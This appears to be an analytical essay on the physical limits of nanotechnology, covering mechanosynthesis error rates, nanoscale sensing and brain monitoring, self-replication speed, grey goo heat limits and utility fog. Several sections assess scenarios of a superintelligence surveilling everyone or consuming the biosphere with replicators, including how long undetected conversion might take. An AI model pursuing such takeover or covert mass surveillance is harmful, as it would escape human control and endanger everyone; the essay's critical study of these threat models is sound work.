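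The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to attach to the sample. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms. This is good evidence for Drexler's view that designers can choose reactions so that unwanted ones rarely happen. But 163 successes in 163 attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

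Blue and colleagues also saw the surface rearrange itself, as Moriarty had warned. The gap left by one missing silicon atom flickered between several shapes even at 4 K. When the researchers made two gaps in neighbouring rows, the silicon atoms left beside them formed a new pair across the trough. Simulations reproduced the resulting images, so designers could probably plan around such changes.

CBN wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. It has filed patents on parts of this work and treats the underlying data as intellectual property, so outsiders can check less than usual.

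### How errors add up

If every step in a sequence has to work, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. For the two four-carbon chains, this is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70 percent. Nine carbon placements at 93 percent each, as in the X, would all succeed a little more than half the time. With 100 placements, the chance falls to 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 percent.

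For longer sequences it is easier to ask what error rate a builder could afford. To have even odds of completing a million steps without a mistake, the error rate e must satisfy:

(1 − e)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = ½

This gives an e of about 7 in 10 million. Building even a very small object would take far more than a million steps. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres wide, smaller than most bacteria, contains about 180 million atoms. The next table shows what would happen if a machine built this cube one atom at a time, at CBN's error rate and at the two rates that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes from *Nanosystems*.

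| Error rate per step | Average number of mistakes in the cube | Chance of a perfect cube |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 (CBN, placing a carbon pair) | 12.6 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million (Drexler's minimal assembler) | 1.8 | about 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ (Drexler's mature systems) | 0.00000018 | more than 99.9999% |

CBN's error rate is about seven million times higher than the one Drexler allowed for his simplest assembler. The rate will probably fall, since these were early experiments in which the probe only moved straight in and out. Cowie and colleagues suggest that some of the failures came from a flexible tool or imperfect aim, and better engineering could reduce both problems, though nobody knows how far such improvements can go.

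It would also be hard to prove that a machine had reached Drexler's error rates. A run of n attempts without a failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/n. To demonstrate an error rate below one in 100 million by counting, researchers would need about 300 million flawless operations in a row. At one per minute, that would take about 570 years.

### Correcting mistakes and automating the work

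A builder who can find and undo mistakes doesn't need such a low error rate at each step. If 93 percent of attempts succeed, redoing the failures would add only seven or eight more per hundred successful placements. But to cut the final error rate from 7 percent to one in 100 million, the builder could miss no more than one mistake in seven million.

The CBN procedure already includes inspection, because the researchers take an image after every attempt. Repair is much less developed. When the silicon-removing tool left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues picked it off with another molecule. The hydrogen replacement of 2017 is another form of repair, which one of the groups named "atomic whiteout" after correction fluid. MacLean and colleagues found that voltage pulses can switch a carbon pair from one arrangement to another, and suggest that this might help to fix pairs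 that settle wrongly. A builder has to repair a mistake before the next layer covers it. Mistakes can also last, because the stability needed in a good product keeps misplaced atoms where they are, and the carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

Some designs avoid repair. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an assembler that its user would throw away after a single error. This works only while errors are rare, and it fails for large devices because radiation is almost certain to damage them.

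Automation would help with the number of steps. It began before modern machine learning, and about a decade ago researchers used many thousands of automated moves to build an atomic memory. More recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe programs that have learned to lift molecules out of a layer one at a time and to position single silver atoms. Other programs detect a bad tip and recondition it. The Nottingham group is now training a system to move caesium atoms using measurements of force and energy loss as well as current.

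The review leaves open whether AI control with error correction could extend atom-by-atom assembly to microscopic or even macroscopic objects, and how close this could come to Drexler's nanofactory. It points out that reliable moves would not be enough, because the system would also have to interpret its images and choose the next step. The group's own experiments show why that is difficult. On bare silicon, surface atoms sit in tilted pairs, and the researchers could flip a pair by pulling on it with a tip. In hundreds of attempts on the undisturbed surface, they never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour.

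### What would a machine need that these structures lack?

CBN's carbon structures are only a thin layer on silicon, not solid objects like a gear or a bearing. Each carbon atom in the chains has two neighbours, while an atom inside a diamond has four. Nobody has yet used this method to build even a small block of diamond. Only four reactions are available so far: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon and adding a carbon pair to another carbon pair.

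Chemists can make larger precise carbon structures by letting molecules react on a metal surface. In *Topological Engineering of a Frustrated Antiferromagnetic Triradical in Aza-Triangulene Architectures* (2025), researchers prepared starting molecules in solution and put them on gold, where they lost hydrogen and became networks of rings. The shape of the starting molecule determines the product, so nobody has to position individual atoms. But the products are flat, and each new product requires a different starting molecule.

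Moving parts would bring further problems, because each part has to come off the surface where it was made, and then something has to carry it to the right place and fit it to other parts. Freitas and Merkle treat this as a separate capability. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page from the Nanofactory Collaboration, the research network they founded, lists four requirements for a nanofactory: mechanosynthesis, the assembly of finished parts, parallel operation on a huge scale, and software for designing the machines. A single medical nanorobot might contain millions of simple parts and many billions of atoms.

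Laboratory work is also much slower than the proposed machines would be. Drexler's minimal assembler would perform about 200 operations per second and build an object as complex as itself in about a day, whereas the CBN team stops to take an image every time the probe goes 0.05 nanometres deeper. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that even one device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of material. A factory would therefore need vast numbers of devices working at once, but CBN carries out each reaction with one probe and one molecule, in a vacuum chamber cooled with liquid helium.

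The present system also cannot copy any part of itself. Each carbon placement uses up one molecular tool, and the researchers then move to another of the tools scattered randomly across the sample. Drexler's machines would recharge their tools and build new ones, whereas chemists make CBN's tools in ordinary laboratory glassware.

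## What could nanotechnology let a superintelligence perceive?

Nobody can yet build a robot the size of a bacterium, so any estimate of what a swarm of them could sense rests on calculation. The Singularity scenarios ask a lot of such swarms. To enforce its rules, Yudkowsky's Sysop would need sensors in the air, inside walls and machines, and perhaps inside people, all reporting to one mind. (In some designs, such as the "utility fog" of linked robots, the same machines would sense and build.)

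The most detailed study of what a single device could measure is Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, which considers robots about a micrometre across working inside the human body.

### What could one tiny sensor detect?

Heat keeps every part of a small sensor moving, and the sensor has to pick out its signal from this background. At body temperature the thermal energy kT is about 4 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules). Suppose the sensor is a spring that a force pushes through a distance x. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* requires the energy stored in the spring to be about 7.4 times kT, which gives the smallest force the sensor can detect:

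F = 2 × 7.4 × kT / x

For a movement of 6 nanometres, the smallest force the sensor could detect is about 10 piconewtons, or 10 trillionths of a newton. Single motor proteins pull with 1 to 14 piconewtons, so the sensor could barely detect one of the stronger ones. A sensor 8 nanometres wide would fail to distinguish two forces 10 piconewtons apart in about 1 in 100 readings, and one 16 nanometres wide in about 1 in 10,000. More than 200,000 of the larger sensors would fit in a cubic micrometre.

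Nerve impulses are easier to detect. The electric field at the surface of a nerve fibre changes by up to 4,500 volts per metre as an impulse passes, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the threshold for field sensors at 100 volts per metre. A device can detect weaker signals by averaging many readings, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so a signal 100 times weaker takes 10,000 times as many.

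A micrometre-sized device would be very poor at seeing distant things. Light waves are about half a micrometre long, so a lens one micrometre wide blurs together anything less than about 35 degrees apart. A swarm could get a sharper picture by combining readings from many places, if it could track each device's position precisely. Inside a person, it could also use that person's better eyesight. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* suggests that robots beside the sensory nerves could pool their readings to detect what the person sees, hears and feels.

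### Power and communication

A simple robot a micrometre across would typically use about 10 picowatts, or 10 trillionths of a watt, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. The bloodstream has enough oxygen for a robot of this size to generate several hundred picowatts by burning glucose. Body heat would supply too little power to run such a robot. In *Powering Nanobots with Body Heat*, Dulay, Boadle and Wigfield (2009) calculated that variations in body temperature would supply at most 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, less than 1/17,000 of a picowatt. Outdoors, a robot could use sunlight. A sensor inside a wall, without light or glucose, would need a wire, a radio beam or stored fuel.

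Sending the readings out is harder than taking them. A transmitter much smaller than its signal's wavelength can't aim the signal, so the signal spreads in all directions. A receiver with a radius of one micrometre, 100 micrometres away, catches only about one part in 40,000 of the signal.

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* sketches a body-wide network of relay robots, spaced 100 micrometres apart, that would pass messages along by sound. The network would need 100 billion robots and give off about 60 watts. It could carry only about a million bits per second over long distances, because each message spreads through the whole network. At that rate, sending one bit from each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about three years. Freitas's claim in the book that nanorobots could report their findings to a doctor within seconds is plausible for a short summary, but not for a full account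 of every cell.

In air, robots could signal with light. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* considers a cloud with a trillion robots per cubic metre, about 100 micrometres apart. With 10 picowatts for signalling, each robot could send its neighbours about 10 bits per second, but the cloud would be nearly opaque. A thinner cloud would be harder to see, but the signal weakens with the square of the distance. With robots a centimetre apart, the cloud would be invisible and each link would carry one bit every 17 minutes. A hidden swarm would therefore need larger relay stations, aimed beams or much more power.

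Heat would also prevent dense clouds from covering the planet. The nearly opaque cloud gives off about 10 watts per cubic metre from signalling alone. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates, fairly generously, that the Earth could tolerate 10¹⁵ watts of heat from active nanomachines. That would allow a layer of this cloud only 20 centimetres deep over the Earth's surface. A superintelligence that wanted to watch the whole planet would do better with sparse, well-placed sensors that reported only when something changed.

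Even then, news from far away would arrive late. As Yudkowsky points out, no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 186,000 miles a second. A message from the far side of the Earth takes at least 0.07 seconds along the surface. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, this would feel like more than 18 hours. A message from Jupiter typically takes about 43 minutes, which would feel like about 80 years. A Sysop for the whole Solar System could not wait for such reports before acting, so it would have to leave most decisions to local systems that followed the same rules.

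### One sensor for every synapse

These scenarios require finer detail from the brain than from anything else. Kurzweil (2005) included nanobots in his forecast in *The Singularity Is Near*. In a 2014 talk, he predicted that they would connect the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud, making human thinking partly non-biological. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), a team that included Freitas and a researcher from Kurzweil's company, used *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* to sketch how this might work. One kind of robot would sit inside each neuron, where nerve impulses start, another in the glial cells, which support the neurons, and a third beside each synapse. The team thought such a system might be possible within 20 to 30 years.

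If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (Yudkowsky's figure) had a sensor with a volume of one cubic micrometre, the sensors would together fill roughly 100 millilitres. This is about 7 percent of the brain's volume and half the volume of the blood in it, and the skull can't expand to make room. Sensors 100 nanometres wide would fill only 0.1 millilitres, about two drops.

Making the sensors smaller solves the space problem, but they also have to use very little power. At one picowatt each, together they would give off 100 watts of heat, while the brain itself runs on about 20. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* treats 100 extra watts as safe if spread through the whole body, but allows only 0.1 watts in the thyroid gland. The book's rule for sizes in between gives a limit of about 4 watts for a brain.

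| Arrangement | Number of sensors | Power of each (picowatts) | Total heat (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per synapse, typical robot | 100 trillion | 10 | 1,000 |
| One per synapse, frugal sensor | 100 trillion | 1 | 100 |
| One per synapse, within the safe limit | 100 trillion | 0.04 | 4 |
| One per neuron, typical robot | 86 billion | 10 | 0.9 |

One typical robot per neuron would be safe by this rule. Each robot could record when its neuron fires, but not the strengths of the thousands of synapses through which that neuron affects others.

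Whether 0.04 picowatts is enough for a synapse sensor depends on how much data it must transmit. In *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012) calculated that live monitoring of every synapse would produce 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 7 petabytes, per second. A receiver needs about 30 zeptojoules to detect one bit above thermal noise, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, so the whole brain's data would require less than 2 milliwatts. That is less than 1/2,000 of the 4-watt limit.

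Broadcasting the data by sound would use up that margin immediately. Because little of the signal reaches the receiver, moving all the data 100 micrometres would take about 66 watts. Data from deep in the brain would need hundreds of such hops. In the 2019 design, the sensors transmit to optical fibres instead. The fibres would take up 30 millilitres and could carry 10¹⁸ bits per second, about 18 times the required rate. The sensors would still have to get their data to the nearest fibre within the heat limit.

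Yudkowsky's brain scan is less demanding because it needs one reading of the brain rather than a live feed. At 10 picowatts each, 400 billion robots would stay within 4 watts, and each would have to visit 250 synapses. At a minute per synapse, the scan would take a little over four hours. The robots wouldn't need to transmit their data. At 1,000 bits per synapse and Feynman's 100 atoms per bit, each robot's record would take up 25 million atoms, a tiny fraction of a cubic micrometre, and the robot could carry it out of the body. The scan would be slightly blurred, since some synapses change within four hours. The robots would also have to squeeze between tightly packed cells without damaging them, which may be harder than limiting their heat.

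These figures assume that only neurons and synapses matter. Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas list earlier estimates of the brain's data rate that run from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁹ bits per second, partly because researchers disagree about which structures process information. The highest estimate counts the microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons. If it were right, just detecting that many bits above thermal noise would take about 10 gigawatts, so no live monitor could work. Most neuroscientists don't think this much detail is necessary, but electrical signals alone may not be enough. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on nanoscale brain probes, calls for devices that would follow many chemical signals at every neuron in a large circuit, and notes that they don't yet exist.

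### Would a complete scan settle what a person wants?

Yudkowsky designed his benevolent AI to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about the right goals, not as the goals themselves. In his example, a programmer types "Fierndly", and the AI should work out that she meant "Friendly". The brain scan would add evidence from the state of her brain to the evidence from what she typed. He thought a complete readout would be enough to settle any remaining question about what she really wanted and why.

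This is plausible for some questions. A scan might show what she meant by an ambiguous instruction, or whether she was lying. But the AI would first have to interpret the record. *AR Might Be the Key to BCI and Eventually Emulation*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces, distinguishes reading a brain from reading a mind, which also requires a dictionary for translating physical states into thoughts. A cooperative person could help compile one. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* suggests that each time someone deliberately recalls a particular number or image, a recognisable pattern of impulses will pass through the same blocks of tissue, each about 200 micrometres wide. Robots could learn this pattern. A wish the person has never put into words would be harder to identify.

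Some questions about what a person wants may have no answer in the brain. If a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to quit, a perfect scan would record both wishes without establishing which one should count. Someone else may support a policy only because of a false belief about its effects. The scan would record that belief, but it wouldn't directly show what the person would want after learning the truth.

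Yudkowsky's AI would follow what its programmers would have said for valid reasons, even if they never said it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A brain scan could help predict this by providing an accurate starting point. But measuring the present brain can't settle which changes count as learning and which would turn the person into someone else, so somebody still has to decide. Yudkowsky's claim that a scan would answer every remaining question is therefore too strong.

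He may be right that a superintelligence wouldn't need one, though. He describes a human mind, at a high level, as a few hundred or a few thousand interacting "chunks", which an AI well above human level could track. If so, it might learn most of what it needed from conversation and behaviour, without putting anything in anyone's head.

### The smallest robots and sensors so far

In the 1990s engineers began using the name "smart dust" for networks of wireless sensors the size of dust grains. The closest thing today may be a robot that engineers in Pennsylvania and Michigan unveiled in December 2025. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives its size as 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt. It carries the Michigan Micro Mote, a tiny computer that Michigan Engineering's *World's smallest programmable robots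 perform tasks* (2025) shows floating above a penny. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* that earlier robots smaller than a millimetre usually had to work without onboard computing.

The robot swims by using an electric field to push ions through the surrounding liquid, so it has no moving parts to break. It can run for months, costs about a penny, and measures temperature to within a third of a degree. Solar cells cover most of its surface and supply 75 nanowatts. To report a temperature, the robot wiggles in a coded pattern, which researchers read through a microscope. The team says it is the first robot this small with a processor, memory and sensors. But it has three million times the volume of a one-cubic-micrometre sensor and uses 75,000 times as much power as the one-picowatt sensor in the brain example. One robot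 for every synapse would fill 300 cubic metres and draw 7.5 megawatts.

Wireless sensors for living tissue are at a similar scale. In 2025, engineers at Cornell University reported an implant about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide that recorded brain activity in mice for more than a year, using light for power and data. The Cell Rover, a small flat antenna, can transmit from inside a living cell without harming it, according to 311 Institute's *Nanobots can now enter your brains cells to spy on them*. Despite that title, the experiment it describes used a frog egg, which is about a millimetre wide and has far more room inside than a human neuron.

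Wired electrodes record from more neurons at once. The number that researchers could record simultaneously doubled about every seven years from the 1950s and had reached the hundreds by the early 2010s. At that pace, recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about two more centuries.

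## How fast could nanotechnology transform matter on a large scale?

Covering a city with sensors, or rebuilding anything bigger than a speck, would take enormous numbers of molecular machines. In the Singularity scenarios, machines make more machines. If their number doubles every hour, one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, becomes a gram of machines in 40 hours. The speed of any large transformation depends on how long a machine takes to copy itself and on what eventually stops the doubling.

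### Why small machines work fast

A robot arm built at half the size in every dimension has parts with a quarter of the cross-section, which can bear a quarter of the force, but it has only an eighth of the mass. It can therefore move with twice the acceleration over half the distance. Its tip reaches the same speed as before and finishes each movement in half the time. By this rule, an arm a millionth of the length makes a million times as many movements per second.

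The tip of the arm in *Nanosystems* would move at only a centimetre per second, but each stroke covers about 10 nanometres, so the arm could make a million strokes per second. Drexler calculates in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that nanoscale machinery could process about a million times as much material per kilogram of equipment as ordinary factory machinery.

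A complete nanofactory would be much slower than that, because it also has to assemble large parts. In an example from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the last stage takes 100 seconds to join eight half-sized blocks into an object a metre across. A module half as big makes each block in 50 seconds, so four of them keep the last stage supplied. The stage before that takes 25 seconds, and so on down to the size of molecules, about 30 stages below. The delays add up to less than 200 seconds, half of which comes from the last stage. Drexler concludes that a whole factory would be about as productive, for its weight, as the final assembly line of a conventional one.

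A rough calculation supports the claim that placing atoms is not the slow part. A factory that made a kilogram of carbon products per hour, one atom at a time, would need about 14 quadrillion arms. If each arm contained 4 million atoms, the arms would weigh about a gram in total.

The factory in *Nanosystems* makes a kilogram of product per hour and weighs about a kilogram itself. If it can make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out. The opening list of claims in *Nanosystems* gives a slightly more cautious figure, with production systems doubling their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours (quoted in Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*).

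Estimated times are shorter for microscopic replicators. *Engines of Creation* allowed a billion atoms for each replicator. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) thought that 70 million might be enough for one with two arms and a simple computer.

| System | Size | Time to copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | about a micrometre | 15–20 minutes |
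| Replicator in *Engines of Creation* | 1 billion atoms | 17 minutes |
| Freitas's smallest replicator | 70 million atoms | 100 seconds |
| Factory in *Nanosystems* | 1 kilogram | 1 hour |

Only the bacteria exist, and the other figures depend on an assumed arm speed and a steady supply of the right molecules. Rintamaki finds the mathematics of *Nanosystems* good enough to be interesting, but expects to stay sceptical about molecular machines building visible objects until someone does it.

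### A hundred doublings

Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, by the estimate that Freitas uses. The number of doublings that would take one device of a trillionth of a gram (10⁻¹⁵ kilograms) to that mass is:

n = log₂(1.1 × 10¹⁵ / 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 100

If each doubling takes one hour, the devices would use all the carbon in just over four days. At 1,000 seconds per doubling it would take 28 hours, and at 100 seconds less than three hours. The exact amount of carbon hardly matters, since halving it removes only one doubling. With one-hour doublings, the devices would together weigh only about 280 grams after two days, and ten hours before the end they would have used a thousandth of the carbon.

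Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. Freitas calls it ecophagy, the eating of an ecosystem, and estimates in his paper how fast it could happen.

The devices would first have to reach the material they consume. Drifting on winds of 10 metres per second from a single release point, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, so travel would take longer than copying. Ten thousand evenly spaced release points would cut the travel time to six hours. Scarce elements could also slow the devices down. Drexler's published designs are 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body is 0.2 percent sulphur, and Freitas calculates that waiting for sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long. A designer who wanted fast copying would presumably use less sulphur.

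### Heat and energy

Heat is harder to design around. Drexler estimated that building with carbon-rich materials would waste about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, unless the designer made a special effort to save energy. Freitas assumes that the Earth's surface has to radiate this heat into space along with the heat from the Sun, which gives a minimum time:

t = EM / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here E is the energy wasted per kilogram, M the mass to be converted, R the Earth's radius and T the highest average temperature allowed, in kelvin. P is the incoming sunlight (1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and ε, about 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. The formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it gives an average temperature of 8 °C when there is no waste heat.

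If the surface warms by 4 °C, the Earth can shed an extra 10¹⁶ watts, enough for the machines to make 100 million kilograms of product per second. On the one-hour schedule, they reach that rate after about 88 doublings, in under four days. After that, the total mass can grow only at a constant rate, so the last twelve doublings take nearly all the time.

Freitas's answer for a warming of 4 °C is about 20 months. He gets it by counting 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter. But Drexler's figure was for a kilogram of product, and less than a quarter of living matter is carbon. Counting only the carbon brings the time down to about four months. (Freitas's version also releases 5 × 10²³ joules, five times what he says the whole biosphere would give off if it burned.)

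| Average surface temperature | Extra heat the Earth can shed | Time, counting all living matter | Time, counting only carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 10¹⁶ watts | 19 months | 4 months |
| 27 °C | 5 × 10¹⁶ watts | 4 months | 3.5 weeks |
| 100 °C | 4 × 10¹⁷ watts | 2 weeks | 3.5 days |

Freitas chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. The 20-month estimate therefore applies to machines trying to avoid detection. If they didn't need to hide, they could finish in one to three weeks, including the initial doublings, although above 100 °C they would lose the liquid water in living matter. Efficiency matters even more than temperature. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, heat would add only a few hours to the original four days. Freitas knew of no design that was nearly that efficient.

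McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, disputed the assumption that all the waste heat must raise the machines' operating temperature. He has a point in principle, since by Freitas's own figures the oceans and land could absorb the heat from burning the biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas answers that the machines would be sitting on plants surrounded by air, which conducts heat poorly. To use the oceans as a heat sink, they would have to carry either the heat or their food there.

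Heat would set the speed at which inefficient machines converted living matter, but they could also run out of energy before they finished. Supplying a kilogram of carbon takes about 4.3 kilograms of living matter. Burning all of that matter would release about 80 megajoules if it were similar to wood, which is less than the 100 megajoules wasted in building the product, and carbon that ends up in the product can't also be fuel. These machines would therefore need sunlight as well.

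### Living on air or rock

Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" would need only air and sunlight. Freitas analysed machines of this kind, made almost entirely of elements found in air, and called them "gray dust".

Freitas calculated that a machine one micrometre in radius would need 12,300 seconds to collect enough carbon from the air's scarce carbon dioxide to copy itself. His formula requires the fraction of air molecules that are carbon dioxide, but he used carbon's fraction of the air's mass, which is about a quarter as large. The correct fraction gives about 3,400 seconds. With this correction, sunlight is clearly the tighter limit, since the same machine would need 11,000 to 53,000 seconds to gather enough energy to copy itself. Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface area relative to their mass.

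Eventually the machines would shade each other. If each had a radius of 275 nanometres, about 370 million tonnes of them would block the sunlight over the whole Earth, using less than a thousandth of the carbon in the air. Freitas calculates that a single machine could multiply to that point in two days. Instruments would detect the machines when they blocked 1 percent of the light, and by his calculation they would block nearly all of it three and a half hours later. Growth would then stop being exponential, and converting the rest of the carbon would take another 72 days.

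Yudkowsky thinks these estimates overstate how much time people would have, because Freitas assumed radiation shielding. The shield makes up 99 percent of the machine's mass, and the working core has a radius of only 59 nanometres. Without the shield, the copying time would fall from about 46 minutes to 10, and the warning time from three and a half hours to 45 minutes.

But the shield protects the machine from ultraviolet light. By Freitas's formula, this light would break more than 700 bonds per second in an unshielded core in bright sun, or nearly half a million while the machine made one copy. Tolerating some damage doesn't help much. By his calculation, the smallest machine that can copy itself once before failing has a radius of 230 nanometres if one broken bond disables it, and 175 nanometres if it can survive a hundred. To do without the shield, a machine would have to repair itself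 continually, as bacteria do. Freitas's estimate also assumes full sunlight around the clock, which errs in the other direction.

Energy is by far the first limit on how fast nanomachines could transform rock. Natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Machines on the surface could use sunlight instead. Freitas calculates that if they covered all the land, they could convert about 60 million kilograms of rock per second. At that rate, they would take two and a half years to convert a mass of rock equal to that of all living things, which would use up only the top centimetre of ground, and about three billion years to convert the whole planet. A superintelligence that wanted to take the Earth apart would need a source of energy far larger than the sunlight falling on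 it.

### Could free-living replicators exist?

These calculations assume that a machine can copy itself in the open. The 2023 essay *grey goo is unlikely* argues that no such machine could do better than existing life. Most of its argument is about what would fill the inside of such a machine.

Building with diamond requires a high vacuum, because the reactive molecules would otherwise react with everything around them. But a free-living machine has to take in food and pass it between compartments. Gas would leak in each time, and pumping it out would take too much energy. Without a liquid, loose parts would also stick together. If the machine contains water instead, it can't build diamond, and metal parts corrode.

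The essay also argues that positioning arms would be a burden to a machine that lives on wild food. The machine would need enzymes to digest the food and make building blocks, and enzymes only work if they can change shape. That flexibility prevents them from placing anything precisely at the end of a rigid arm. The arms would therefore be an extra system alongside ordinary biochemistry, useful only for building more arms. In an open environment, microbes without the arms would outcompete the machine.

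In a reply, Thomas Kwa objected that the essay raced through too many points and that the tools simulated for building diamond don't resemble enzymes. Another commenter noticed that the essay considers each problem separately and assumes the usual biological solution to the others. For example, electricity or a moving rod can carry power into a sealed vacuum, so the machine doesn't have to let in fuel molecules. It would still have to let in building material, and this part of the essay's case is hard to answer because no one has designed an airlock of that size that works in dirty water.

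The same commenter granted that artificial replicators might well copy themselves more slowly than bacteria, and suggested using both. Modified microbes would eat and multiply, and dry machinery would make things that biology can't, such as very good computers. This combination is a serious problem for anyone who finds the essay reassuring about superintelligence, though its author doesn't and accepts that an AI might have other routes to power. It also makes the comparison with bacteria less important. A machine that doubled only as fast as a typical alga, every 10 to 20 hours, could in principle complete a hundred doublings in six to twelve weeks. Algae don't do this because they run out of nutrients and other organisms eat them.

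*grey goo requires ai* argues that control would be the limit on speed, because replicators would need powerful AI inside them to cope with many environments and overcome human resistance. Bacteria live nearly everywhere without any intelligence, so replicators may not need AI to cope with different environments. They might still need it to overcome active human resistance. But a machine with 70 million atoms couldn't contain a superintelligence, so it would have to follow a fixed program or wait for instructions.

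### Factories that make factories

Since *Nanosystems*, Drexler's plans have relied on factories instead of free-living machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and distracted from serious issues such as strategic competition. A nanofactory that is fixed in place and runs on prepared chemicals and mains power can't escape and consume a forest. It also avoids nearly all the problems described in *grey goo is unlikely*, because it can keep its vacuum sealed and receive purified ingredients.

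A nanofactory could multiply quickly if its owner told it to make more factories. One kilogram of factory, doubling every hour, would become a billion tonnes in 40 hours if nothing interfered. But if building each kilogram took 100 megajoules, each one-kilogram factory would draw about 28 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary house uses. Humanity's entire energy consumption in 1998 was about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. The factories would need that much power by the second day, when together they weighed only about 430,000 tonnes.

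With that much power, the factories could make about 10 million tonnes of products a day, roughly twice the mass of steel the world now produces. Even at that rate, transforming matter on a large scale would take time. Energy would limit production, though the supply of purified chemicals might limit it sooner. To keep growing, the factories would have to build more power plants, probably solar panels, which would need space.

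### Utility fog

A nanofactory has to build each object anew. Hall (1993), in *Utility Fog*, proposed instead making many tiny robots once and letting them rearrange themselves into whatever object the user wants.

Each robot, or "foglet", is about 100 micrometres across, the width of a thick human hair. It has a round body with twelve telescoping arms, each ending in a three-fingered gripper. The foglets grip one another to form a rigid lattice, and they share power and data through their grippers. The lattice changes shape when layers of foglets move hand over hand across one another at up to 5 metres per second, so a table could turn into a bed in about a second.

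The program determines what the fog feels like. Each foglet senses the force along its arms. If it resists up to a certain force and then lets go, the fog behaves like a hard, brittle solid. If its arms give way while keeping their total length constant, and grab new neighbours as old ones move out of reach, the fog flows like a liquid. It can also imitate air by moving aside when a person walks through it. The foglets fill only about 3 percent of the space, which would leave air to breathe. They can't imitate food, and a room full of them would look cloudy, so the occupant would wear lenses that showed a computer-generated view.

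Foglets can't copy themselves. Specialised factories would make them, which is Hall's answer to whether the fog could turn into grey goo. Filling a house would take about a quadrillion foglets, so he estimated that each would have to cost less than a billionth of a cent.

The fog would weigh about 200 kilograms per cubic metre, so a room of 50 cubic metres would hold 10 tonnes. Making that much at 100 megajoules per kilogram would use about 280 megawatt-hours, enough to supply an American household with electricity for some 25 years. One nanofactory of the *Nanosystems* kind would need more than a year to make the fog. If the factory and its copies first spent fourteen hours repeatedly doubling their number, they could make it in an hour.

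Running the fog would be harder than making it, mainly because the computers that control it would produce so much heat. Hall assumes controllers that perform a billion instructions per second for each cubic micrometre. Even with the very efficient mechanical computers in *Nanosystems*, one cubic micrometre of controller would give off about a tenth of a microwatt. The room holds roughly 50 trillion foglets, so together they would give off 5 megawatts. To keep the room habitable, nearly all of them would have to be idle at any moment. That may be possible when the fog imitates a table, which mostly stands still, but imitating air around a moving person would keep many foglets busy.

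### Turning matter into computers

A superintelligence might want more computing power above all. Writers on the Singularity call matter arranged to compute as much as possible "computronium". The standard conservative example is Yudkowsky's version of the rod-logic computer from *Nanosystems*, which weighs one kilogram, uses 100 kilowatts and performs 10²¹ operations per second. It therefore uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation.

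Erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit.

| System | Energy per operation (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Rod logic, one instruction | 10⁻¹⁶ | 35,000 |
| Human brain, one synaptic operation | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 70,000 |
| AI chip of the mid-2020s, one 16-bit operation | about 10⁻¹² | about 350 million |

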